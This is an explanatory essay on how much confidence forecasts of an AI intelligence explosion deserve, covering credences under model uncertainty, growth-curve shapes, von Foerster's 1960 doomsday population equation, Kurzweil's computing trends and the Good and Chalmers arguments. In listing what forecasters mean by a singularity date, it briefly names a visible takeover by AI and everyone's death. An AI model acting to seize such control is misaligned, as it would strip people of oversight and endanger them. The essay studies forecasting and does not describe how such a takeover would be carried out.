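# How confident can one be in a coming singularity without a worked-out model?

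## What is being claimed, and what would count as a model of it

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI doing AI research, in which years of advances happen in months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The process he described, in which AI systems build better AI systems that build better ones in turn, is now called recursive self-improvement. Writers on the subject use "takeoff" for the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and "singularity" for the transformation of human affairs they expect to follow an intelligence explosion.

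For decades, talk of a singularity was speculation about machines that nobody knew how to build. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that develop them, and asks governments to prepare for an explosion as an urgent priority. Many people in and around those companies go further and are confident that one is close. Some base their confidence on a model, some on an argument without numbers, and some on evidence that outsiders cannot see.

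### Three claims

Predictions of a coming singularity usually combine three claims: that AI will automate AI research, that this automation will cause an intelligence explosion, and that both will happen by a certain date. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes all three in one paragraph of *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year Patel, a podcast host, had put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months. He expects automated research to compress a lot of progress into one year, and he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

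The evidence for automation is fairly direct, because companies can count what their AI systems do. According to figures from Chan and colleagues, AI wrote only a few percent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and more than four fifths by May 2026. AI did 1% of the company's research and development work by itself, with only broad human supervision, in March 2026 and 26% in August. However, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days.

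None of these figures shows whether an explosion would follow. That depends on whether a much larger automated workforce can more than offset diminishing returns, and on whether computing power, data, long training runs or a few tasks that still need humans limit progress. Chan and colleagues treat this as a separate question and call the evidence on it preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. Predicting a date also requires knowing how fast each step would happen.

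Researchers' opinions divide along the same line. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described much the same path, from AI that helps with programming to AI that does research on its own, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Yet 16 of the transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The sample was small and not random (182 people received invitations), so it is better evidence of where people disagree than of how many take each side.

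Each claim needs its own credence, which is a degree of confidence expressed as a probability. Suppose someone gives 70% to the automation of AI research by 2030, and 60% to an explosion by 2030 if that automation happens. If an explosion can happen only through automation, their credence in an explosion by 2030 is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. This commits them to thinking an explosion by then is less likely than not, even though they think each step is likely.

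Two people who both give 2028 as their timeline may be predicting different things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists some of the events people have in mind: an AI system with particular abilities, AI taking over AI research, effects in the physical world, a point after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover by AI, and everybody's death. A year in a headline also doesn't show how confident the forecaster is, since even the most likely year might have only a one in five chance. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario of an intelligence explosion in that year, and later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later.

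A claim can also be right about the direction of change but wrong about its size. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is sceptical of imminent superintelligence but knows of no conclusive argument against it. He thinks the best objections show at most that its proponents are wrong about speed and scale. On that view, one can be nearly certain that AI will speed up AI research but quite doubtful that ten years of progress will happen in one.

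### Checking a credence

The usual check on credences is calibration. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims they hold at 80% confidence come true. Williams recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of prediction, gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025. One such miss proves little, since events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 2.3% should still happen about once in 43 tries. A run of misses in one direction is stronger evidence, and even the sceptic Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

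Nobody has a calibration record on intelligence explosions, because none has occurred. Success on related questions gives a forecaster some credibility, but being right about mathematics contests is only weak evidence of being right about feedback loops. The alternative to relying on a forecaster's record is to have a model and check it.

### What counts as a model

A worked-out model specifies the quantities involved, their values and how they affect each other, precisely enough to give predictions that could fail. It can be very small. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes one that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff devised in 1985. Suppose that AI does the research that keeps computing speeds doubling. Each doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six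 months, and the infinite series of doublings is over after four years.

This is surely wrong as a description of real chip-making. Ord points out that each past doubling took more labour and capital than the last, and that physics sets limits. But it is testable, since finding that the second doubling took two years would have refuted it.

In judging how much confidence a belief deserves, one can distinguish four cases: the model behind it is absent, unpublished, published but untested, or published and tested. Good's argument has no model, since it contains no numbers. Those who call belief in the singularity a kind of faith also mean that it has no model, and as far as his critics could tell, Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast of a sudden takeoff had none either.

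An unpublished model is a model or body of evidence that someone relies on but others cannot inspect. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Deciding how much of the report to believe therefore takes a lot of guesswork, as Smith (2026) observes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* METR's staff did see the material, so their estimate is more credible than a company's unsupported claim, but outsiders still cannot repeat the reasoning.

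Growth models of automated AI research have been published but so far not tested. Chan and colleagues use one to calculate that, if nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Full automation has not happened, so no observation could yet contradict this figure. The researchers also warn that economists have validated equations of this kind only against growth of a few percent a year. Models that predict no explosion, because the feedback loop is too weak, too slow or too short of computing power, are also untested.

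Published and tested models include the equation that predicted world population would become infinite in November 2026, Ray Kurzweil's trends in computing, and the curves that researchers fit to AI's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI system completes half the time. Each new system tests the curves again. The forecasting models known as biological anchors and *AI 2027* have also undergone outside checks, though not every model that is tested passes. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found measurable progress running at roughly 65% of the pace in the scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Their check covered only the scenario's first months, so it could not test the intelligence explosion at its end.

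### Three shapes of growth

Most of these models amount to a claim about the shape of a curve. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, as in Solomonoff's example. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling, called the plateau. In the table, all three curves start at 1, and the sigmoid has a ceiling of 100.

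| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 4.0 | infinite | 3.9 |
| 8 | 16 | no value | 14 |
| 12 | 64 | no value | 39 |
| 20 | 1,024 | no value | 91 |

The curves differ in how the speed of growth depends on the current size, A. In the exponential column, A grows at a rate of 0.35 × A per year, so doubling A doubles the speed. In the hyperbolic column, the rate is A² ÷ 4, so doubling A quadruples the speed. The sigmoid follows the exponential rule multiplied by (1 − A/100), which has little effect while A is small but slows growth toward zero as A nears 100.

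The columns match at year 2. The hyperbola soon diverges from the others, but the exponential and the sigmoid are still within a few percent of each other at year 4, and real measurements are seldom that precise. A good exponential fit to past data is therefore poor evidence either that there is no plateau ahead or that one is near.

The date at which the hyperbolic column becomes infinite is a mathematical singularity, a point where the equation fails and not an event anyone should expect to witness. Ord doubts that anybody working in the field believes capability will become infinite; they think the model will stop matching reality before then. The important question is how much growth happens first. In the table's hyperbola, A passes 1,000 about a day and a half before year 4. A hard ceiling at that height would cut off only the last day and a half of the curve and leave a thousandfold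 increase in place. So the objection that "the curve may plateau" has little force unless the objector says at what height and why.

Loose definitions make these shapes hard to tell apart. Field and colleagues read their interviewees a definition in which each AI system builds the next "faster and better than the last time", producing exponential growth. But if each round brings at least the same proportional gain in less time than the last, growth is faster than exponential. AI has shown steady exponential growth on several measures for years without an explosion.

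### Confidence when the model may be wrong

Even if a worked-out model gave a high probability of an intelligence explosion, it would be a mistake to adopt that number as one's own credence. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why with the example of an expert who calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance. That figure is only the chance of catastrophe if the expert's argument is sound. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

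Their rule applies to any claim S for which someone offers a model:

P(S) = P(S | model sound) × P(model sound) + P(S | model unsound) × P(model unsound)

The vertical bar means "supposing that". Suppose a model gives a 95% probability of an intelligence explosion by some date, and the model has a 60% chance of being sound. If it is unsound, one uses the probability one would have assigned without it, say 20%. The overall credence is then 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.57 + 0.08 = 0.65, or 65%.

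Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, the model built on that theory, and the calculation, any of which may fail. If there is a 90% chance that the theory is adequate, a 70% chance that the model is adequate given the theory, and a 95% chance that the calculation is right, the chance that all three hold is about 60%. They use retractions of medical papers to estimate a rate of serious flaws between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, which they regard as a lower bound. A forecast of something that has never happened surely deserves more doubt than a typical medical paper.

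The fallback estimate also needs grounds, and Ord and colleagues consider it generally the harder number to supply. In the example, a fallback of 5% lowers the credence to 59%, and one of 50% raises it to 77%. Zero is rarely right, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion, and 50% is no more neutral than any other figure. The estimate could be based on how often comparable forecasts have come true, or on other arguments that do not share the model's assumptions. Without a model, the whole credence rests on the fallback.

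A second model helps if it is independent of the first. If two independent models each have a 40% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is only 16%. But independent models are hard to find. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives several extrapolations to the date when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI, with results ranging from early 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's own figures, so an error in those inputs would affect most of them.

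Doubt about a model does not always lower one's credence in a coming singularity. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of the same group's model-based forecasts had given a probability of under 4% to the speed-up that they now infer from METR's report. That counts against the model, but the model erred by predicting too little speed-up, and the forecasters responded by making their dates earlier.

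### Opinion in late 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compared their forecasts on Patel's podcast in November 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo says that full automation of AI research in 2027 is slightly more likely than not, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within about three years at over 50%. Erdil puts it at 10 to 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Naam is more doubtful still, and argues that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Patel, by contrast, kept to his forecast when he answered his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

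Erdil argues that the existing evidence is "not sufficient to give high credence" to a feedback loop that runs on a fixed stock of computing power through many orders of magnitude of improvement, though he does not call an explosion impossible. Kokotajlo also admits some uncertainty about how far progress would accelerate after automation, but their credences still differ by a factor of at least two and a half.

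## Two extrapolated curves: world population and Kurzweil's computing trends

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) derived an equation for world population from an assumption about human cooperation and fitted it to nearly two thousand years of population estimates. The equation made population infinite in November 2026, and it is one of the few models of runaway growth whose predicted date has passed. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the amount of computing that a dollar buys to predict human-level AI in 2029 and a singularity in 2045. Those years are still ahead, but other people have graded his predictions for 2009 and 2019.

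### From cooperation to infinity

Let N be the number of people in the world, and a the number of births minus deaths per person per year. Population then grows at the rate

dN/dt = aN

If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists usually let a fall as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food, and the result is a sigmoid. This works well for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and colleagues thought people were different because they communicate. People can form coalitions, until the whole species acts like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may be better at feeding itself and avoiding hazards. So they let a rise with population:

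a = a₀N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants that have to come from the data. The case k = 1 is the easiest to follow. Growth is then a₀N² per year, which is the hyperbolic rule. To see why it leads to infinity, consider 1/N instead of N. Its rate of change is −(1/N²) × dN/dt, which works out as −a₀. So 1/N falls by the same amount every year, and anything that does so reaches zero on a definite date. When 1/N is zero, N is infinite. Other values of k give the same result with a slightly different curve:

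N = K ÷ (t₀ − t)^k

In this formula t is the calendar year, t₀ is the date of infinite population, and K depends on a₀ and k.

The researchers collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed to copy one another. They then chose the constants that made the squared errors as small as possible, and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.990

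The date 2026.87 is 13 November 2026. The typical error was about 7%, which is small for data that include guesses about the Roman Empire's population.

They gave their own date a margin of about ten years, and also applied the equation to earlier population figures. With the figures of his day, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But all three would have needed an equation that somebody chose after seeing the data up to 1958, so the shrinking errors are not a record of improving forecasts. The exercise shows that one curve passes close to all the points, but not that anyone could have picked that curve in advance.

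Two of the paper's other constants don't follow from the fitted ones. With k = 0.990, the time until population doubles should be 0.503 times the years remaining, but the paper gives 0.445. For 1960, the first constant gives 34 years and the second gives 30. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives about 30 years, which matches the smaller constant. The paper also gives a₀ as 5.5 × 10⁻¹², whereas K and k imply about 4.3 × 10⁻¹². Treating k as exactly 1 in that step produces the published value. Neither slip changes the population forecast.

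### The forecast against the count

The table compares the formula's value at the start of each year with the approximate number of people alive. The last column is the growth rate the formula requires, which is 0.99 divided by the years remaining.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth required by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% a year |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% a year |
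| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% a year |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% a year |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% a year |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% a year |

The formula gives a population of 131 billion for the middle of 2025. Yet for more than thirty years after its publication, the real population was higher than it predicted. Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still higher in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, but that by 2010 the data no longer supported the model.

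Sources disagree by decades about when population growth stopped following the hyperbolic curve. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says the curve's accuracy began to falter around 1993. *End of the world in 2026?* puts the change at about 2000. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) says growth diverged from the curve within a few years of the 1960 paper, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) finds a different pattern over the last six decades.

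Separating the growth rate from the total resolves most of the disagreement. The growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. At its peak it was higher than the formula required, so the actual population rose above the predicted one and stayed above it until the mid-1990s. In 1990 the equation still looked accurate to anyone who checked only the totals, even though its central assumption, that growth per person rises with population, had been false for about twenty years.

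The main reason is that people chose to have fewer children. The global birth rate has roughly halved since 1960, according to Shendruk.

The equation would have failed eventually even without that choice, because people can reproduce only so fast. Kenya, one of the fastest-growing countries of the 1980s, grew by about 4% a year. Under the equation, the whole world would have to grow faster than that from 2002, when the population would be about 7.5 billion. A sceptic in 1960 could therefore have explained why the curve had to bend and named a point by which it would. That point would have been only an upper limit, since the curve actually bent earlier and for a different reason.

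The published margin of error, 5.5 years on the fitted date, did not cover the outcome either. Moving the date 5.5 years later, with the other constants unchanged, still gives about 25 billion people for 2025, and moving it 11 years later gives 14 billion. Such margins leave out the possibility that the equation itself is wrong, which is the kind of error that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg warn about.

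### How seriously the authors meant the date

The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs. According to the paper's subtitle, population would approach infinity only "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia".

Von Foerster and his colleagues did not want the condition to hold. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for keeping population at a chosen level, and calculated that it would mean cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. Cohen complains that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is a fair criticism of the equation, which has no term for such a choice, but a less fair one of the paper, which recommended smaller families.

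It is harder to tell how much of the rest was serious. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and says that von Foerster meant it as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that a model with fixed rules cannot predict a system that adapts. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and is less sure. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character in public. He defended the article vigorously against critics, and once wrote a withering reply to a letter before learning that the letter was a joke.

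Rocha's account comes from conversations with von Foerster long after publication. In the 1960 paper, von Foerster and colleagues wrote with more confidence than a pure parody would need. They concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would go on feeding a growing population for at least three more generations. They have been right so far, though many people at the time expected mass famine. It seems most likely that they believed in their mechanism for population growth but did not believe the population would become infinite.

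### A refit with newer data

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that the hyperbola holds only from about 1700 to 2000, not for the two thousand years the original authors assumed. Before 1700, population followed a much slower curve. Around that year the speed of growth quadrupled, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels.

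His method is to plot 1/N against time, since hyperbolic growth then appears as a straight line. The line for 1800 to 2000 is nearly straight and reaches zero in 2030, only four years later than the original date. After 2000 the points bend away from it. To follow them, Yakovenko borrows a formula from physics:

N = K ÷ √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

K is now 2.63 × 10¹¹. Well before 2030, the 32 makes little difference and the formula is almost the old hyperbola. Near 2030, the 32 keeps the denominator from reaching zero, so population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of becoming infinite. Because the formula is symmetrical, population then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062.

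Yakovenko's figure for 2023 is 8.062 billion, and the world has been adding about 70 million people a year. At that rate, the total passes his predicted maximum in 2026. This is only weak evidence against his prediction, because the excess is tiny and nobody knows world population to within 1%. His predicted decline after 2030 is a better test. The United Nations' central projection is that population will rise to about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, and the data up to 2023 did not require a symmetrical curve.

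The refit also shows that the data did not fix the date precisely. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette had tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the date of infinite population, and each gave a decent fit to the figures up to 2000. He rules out 2040 and 2050 because his formula cannot match the years after 2000 if it starts from those dates, but a different formula for the slowdown might not have excluded them.

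### Whether AI could restart the loop

In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that AI might restore the growth trend that had broken. He credited most of the good ideas to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and called the argument very speculative.

Alexander starts from the loop behind the population equation. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food and other goods, and these support more people. He points out that the world economy shows the same acceleration as population. Its doubling time shrank for thousands of years along a line that pointed to the early 21st century, and stopped shrinking around 1960. (He has population leaving its curve in 1961, which is roughly right for the growth rate but about three decades too early for the total.)

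His explanation is that rich societies stopped turning extra wealth into extra children. They built machines instead, but machines such as tractors don't invent better machines, so extra wealth no longer produced more inventors. Growth can accelerate again if money can buy AI systems that do research and that research produces more money. Alexander expects some other bottleneck to stop the acceleration eventually, though possibly not before the world has become very strange.

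A small calculation shows what this does to the forecast. Suppose an economy with output Y spends a share s of it on AI researchers, each costing p. It can afford sY/p of them. If each one adds an amount g to the economy's growth rate, then

dY/dt = (gs/p) × Y²

This has the same form as the population equation with k = 1, so output becomes infinite on a definite date. The time remaining is 1 divided by the initial growth rate. Halving the price of an AI researcher doubles that rate and so halves the wait. If AI research at first makes the economy grow by 2% a year, the date is 50 years away, and at 10% a year it is 10 years away.

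None of these quantities appears in the fit to human population. The population data, which run from the time of Christ to 1958, contain no information about what an AI researcher costs or how much it discovers. The argument also needs an assumption about whether ideas get harder to find. If the research needed for each 1% gain grows in proportion to output, the growth rate stays constant and output no longer becomes infinite at a finite date. Estimating that effect is the main task of modern hyperbolic models of AI research.

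So Alexander's argument replaces the 1960 forecast with a new one that has the same shape but different causes and no date. History provides some evidence that a loop of this kind can run for centuries, which makes the idea less exotic than it sounds. The rest of the case depends on facts about AI. Some of these support his argument more than they did when he wrote, because AI systems now do a substantial share of the research at the companies that build them.

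### What Kurzweil measured and what he inferred

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil proposed a "law of accelerating returns" that does not depend on population. He argued that technology speeds up because each generation of tools helps to build the next. For example, engineers use computers to design faster computers.

Kurzweil's main evidence is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. He traced it back to about 1900 through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. In 2001 he wrote that it had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and that the doubling time had since shortened to one year. That is faster than exponential growth, but in his equations the number of calculations never reaches infinity.

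Kurzweil's date of 2045 is the year in which his curve crosses a threshold he chose, not a mathematical singularity. He put the human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform 10²⁶. By the mid-2040s, he calculated, $1,000 would buy that much computing power. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would add capacity for 10³⁵ calculations per second each year, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil judged that this would be enough to transform human life, but a threshold of a million times would have given an earlier date.

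The predicted date is less sensitive than it might seem to errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power. If computing per dollar doubles every year, an estimate that is a thousand times too low makes the predicted date only about ten years too early. If it doubles every two years, the same error makes the date about twenty years too early.

That is roughly where the trend went wrong. Computing had become enormously cheaper by 2019, but more slowly than Kurzweil expected. He had predicted that by then a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars, or about $6,000 at 2019 prices, would match the brain, which he then put at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. A top consumer graphics card in 2019 cost about $1,000 and performed some 13 trillion standard operations per second. Six of them, for about $6,000, fell short of his figure by a factor of about 250, or eight doublings. The shortfall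 drops to a factor of about 30 if one counts the faster, less precise arithmetic that neural networks use.

The other steps in Kurzweil's argument were not based on measurements. The price of computing does not show when anyone will write software as capable as a person. Kurzweil was right that cheap computing would matter a great deal, but he expected such software to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain, and most of the progress came instead from training large neural networks on huge amounts of data.

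Kurzweil answers the objection that the curve may plateau. He accepts that every technology follows a sigmoid and levels off at a limit. But he argues that as one technology approaches its limit, engineers have more reason to develop a successor, and the series of sigmoids adds up to continued growth. For example, transistors took over when vacuum tubes stopped shrinking. This is a good answer to anyone who points only to the limits of current chips, but it rests on just four such transitions and does not explain why a successor must always be available in time.

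### How his predictions scored

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* has long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 Kurzweil himself graded 147 of the predictions for 2009. He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong, and so claimed a success rate of 86%.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, arranged a more independent check. He divided the text for 2009 into about 170 claims and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated about half as true or weakly true. The misses included predictions that people would dictate most text to computers and that translating telephones would be in common use.

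Half is a respectable score for specific claims made ten years ahead, many of which would have sounded unlikely in 1999. The predictions for 2019 did much worse. When Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with about a hundred of them, volunteers judged only about a quarter true or weakly true, and more than half simply false.

Kurzweil did not attach probabilities to these predictions, so nobody can calculate his calibration exactly. But he stated them with little hedging and later judged that he had been right 86% of the time. If he had been about that confident when he made them, he would have been badly overconfident at ten years and far more so at twenty. The predictions are not all independent tests, because several depend on the same assumptions about hardware. Some of the failed predictions also came true later, such as phones that translate speech, which arrived several years after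 he expected.

This record is a poor reason to trust a date 46 years after the book appeared. The case for 2029 is better, but mostly because of evidence that Kurzweil did not have. Kokotajlo and Patel base their early dates on what AI systems can do now, and would hold much the same view if Kurzweil had never drawn his chart. If 2029 is right, Kurzweil will deserve credit for naming it in the 1990s, but that would not confirm 2045, which depends on what AI does after it reaches human level.

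### When the cause can change

The population formula was a good short-range forecast. With constants fixed in 1960, it stays within about 13% of the true figures in the table for four decades. It failed in the stretch that made it famous, where it required growth rates that no large population had ever had. A good fit to the past is decent evidence about the next few points on a curve, where conditions will probably be similar. It is much weaker evidence about the part where growth becomes extreme, because whatever drives the growth would have to keep working under conditions that nobody has observed.

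Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance that a cause persists, using only its record of success so far. If a pattern has held for n years, the rule puts the probability that it will hold for m more at (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). In 1960 the hyperbola had to last another 66 years. If it had already held for 1,958 years, as von Foerster and colleagues believed, the probability was 97%. If it had held only since 1700, as Yakovenko finds, the probability was 80%. Kurzweil counts four successful transitions between technologies, for which the same rule puts the chance of a fifth at 5 in 6.

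These figures are only starting points, because the rule uses only the length of time a trend has lasted. A forecast should also use whatever is known about the trend's cause. The 2026 dispute over whether METR's time-horizon curve will flatten is partly about causes too, since past scores cannot show whether the computing power and research behind them will keep growing.

Relevant knowledge was available in 1960. The United States had approved the contraceptive pill in May, six months before the paper came out. MacEachern found a letter among von Foerster's papers from a woman in Nova Scotia who had read about the forecast that November. She was pregnant again in middle age and had no reliable birth control. She told him that overpopulation would soon take care of itself if women could have only the children they wanted. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with everything she said.

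## The argument for an intelligence explosion without numbers

The original case for an intelligence explosion starts from a proposed cause, a machine that can design better machines, and works out what would follow, rather than extrapolating a curve. I. J. Good published the best-known version in 1965, and the philosopher David Chalmers rewrote it in 2010 as a list of premises and a conclusion. The conclusion follows from the premises, but one premise concerns how much each generation of AI can improve on the last, and neither Good nor Chalmers measured that.

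### Good's reasoning

Good (1962) sketched the idea in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, three years before his famous paper. He supposed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine at the level of a human baby would then cost many times as much, and one at the level of a baby Newton would cost a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected science to advance far faster after that than it ever had.

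In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued for an intelligence explosion in only a few sentences. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He also expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which looks like a good guess today.

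An ultraintelligent machine's ability to design a better machine follows almost from the definition, but it guarantees only one improved machine. An explosion needs a long series of them, with gains that do not shrink too quickly. Good says an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he does not argue that the first improvement would lead to such a series.

He had thought about ways the series might stop. In 1962 he considered that machines might have a ceiling and remain useful only for storing information, translating and composing uninspired music. He also wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would become impossible to organise, as a company or country can when it grows too large. He judged it "odds on" that no ceiling existed, a credence above 50%, but gave no calculation.

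### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wanted anyone who rejects the conclusion to have to say which step fails. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than any human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs as follows:

1. AI will exist before long, unless a defeater prevents it.
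2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, unless a defeater prevents it.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, unless a defeater prevents it.

Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, unless a defeater prevents it.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build such systems. Chalmers keeps the definition this narrow because the conclusion would be empty if "defeater" covered everything that might prevent superintelligence. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

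Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a weakness in the evolutionary argument. Intelligence might evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets, and anyone considering the argument would still be on one of them. Chalmers later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

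AI progress since then supports the premise more strongly than either argument does. In 2010 Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over 50%, and wrote that he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible because, as he remarks, better sex would not produce more intelligent babies. Brain simulation is not extendible either, since a more accurate simulation would not be more intelligent. But programmers can nearly always improve a program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. Machine learning has turned out to be the main route to capable AI, so this premise also looks stronger than it did. The premise requires only a modest step beyond the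 human level.

The third premise requires a large increase in intelligence, which Chalmers argues would happen in steps. Humans, or a machine they have built, create the first AI+. Because that system is more intelligent than its creator, it can create another that exceeds its own intelligence by at least the same margin, and so on until the series reaches AI++. Every step depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

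### Why the proportionality thesis carries the argument

Suppose that human designers score 100 on some scale of intelligence and build a machine that scores 110. Let q be the size of each gain divided by the gain before it. After n generations the score is

100 + 10 × (1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹)

If q is below 1, the sum in brackets never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − q), however many generations there are. If q is 1 or more, it grows without limit.

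| Generation | Each gain 90% of the last | Each gain equal to the last | Each gain 110% of the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 119 | 120 | 121 |
| 10 | 165 | 200 | 259 |
| 50 | 199 | 600 | 11,739 |
| 100 | 200 | 1,100 | about 1.4 million |

If q is 90%, a hundred generations of self-improvement only double the original score. If q is 110%, they multiply it by almost 14,000. Yet after two generations the scores are 119 and 121, too close for any existing intelligence test to reliably tell apart.

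In the right-hand column, each machine scores 10% more than its designer, which is what the proportionality thesis means if one measures gains as percentages. Chalmers himself says the thesis could fail if a 10% increase led to a 5% increase, then 2.5%, and so on. Scores would then level off about 21% above the starting point.

Chalmers notes that the thesis could hold for only a hundred generations or so, and for only one kind of system, and still lead to AI++. It need not even be strictly true. If each gain is 99% of the last, the score has a ceiling of 1,100, or eleven times the human level. Showing that returns diminish is therefore not enough to rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how fast they diminish.

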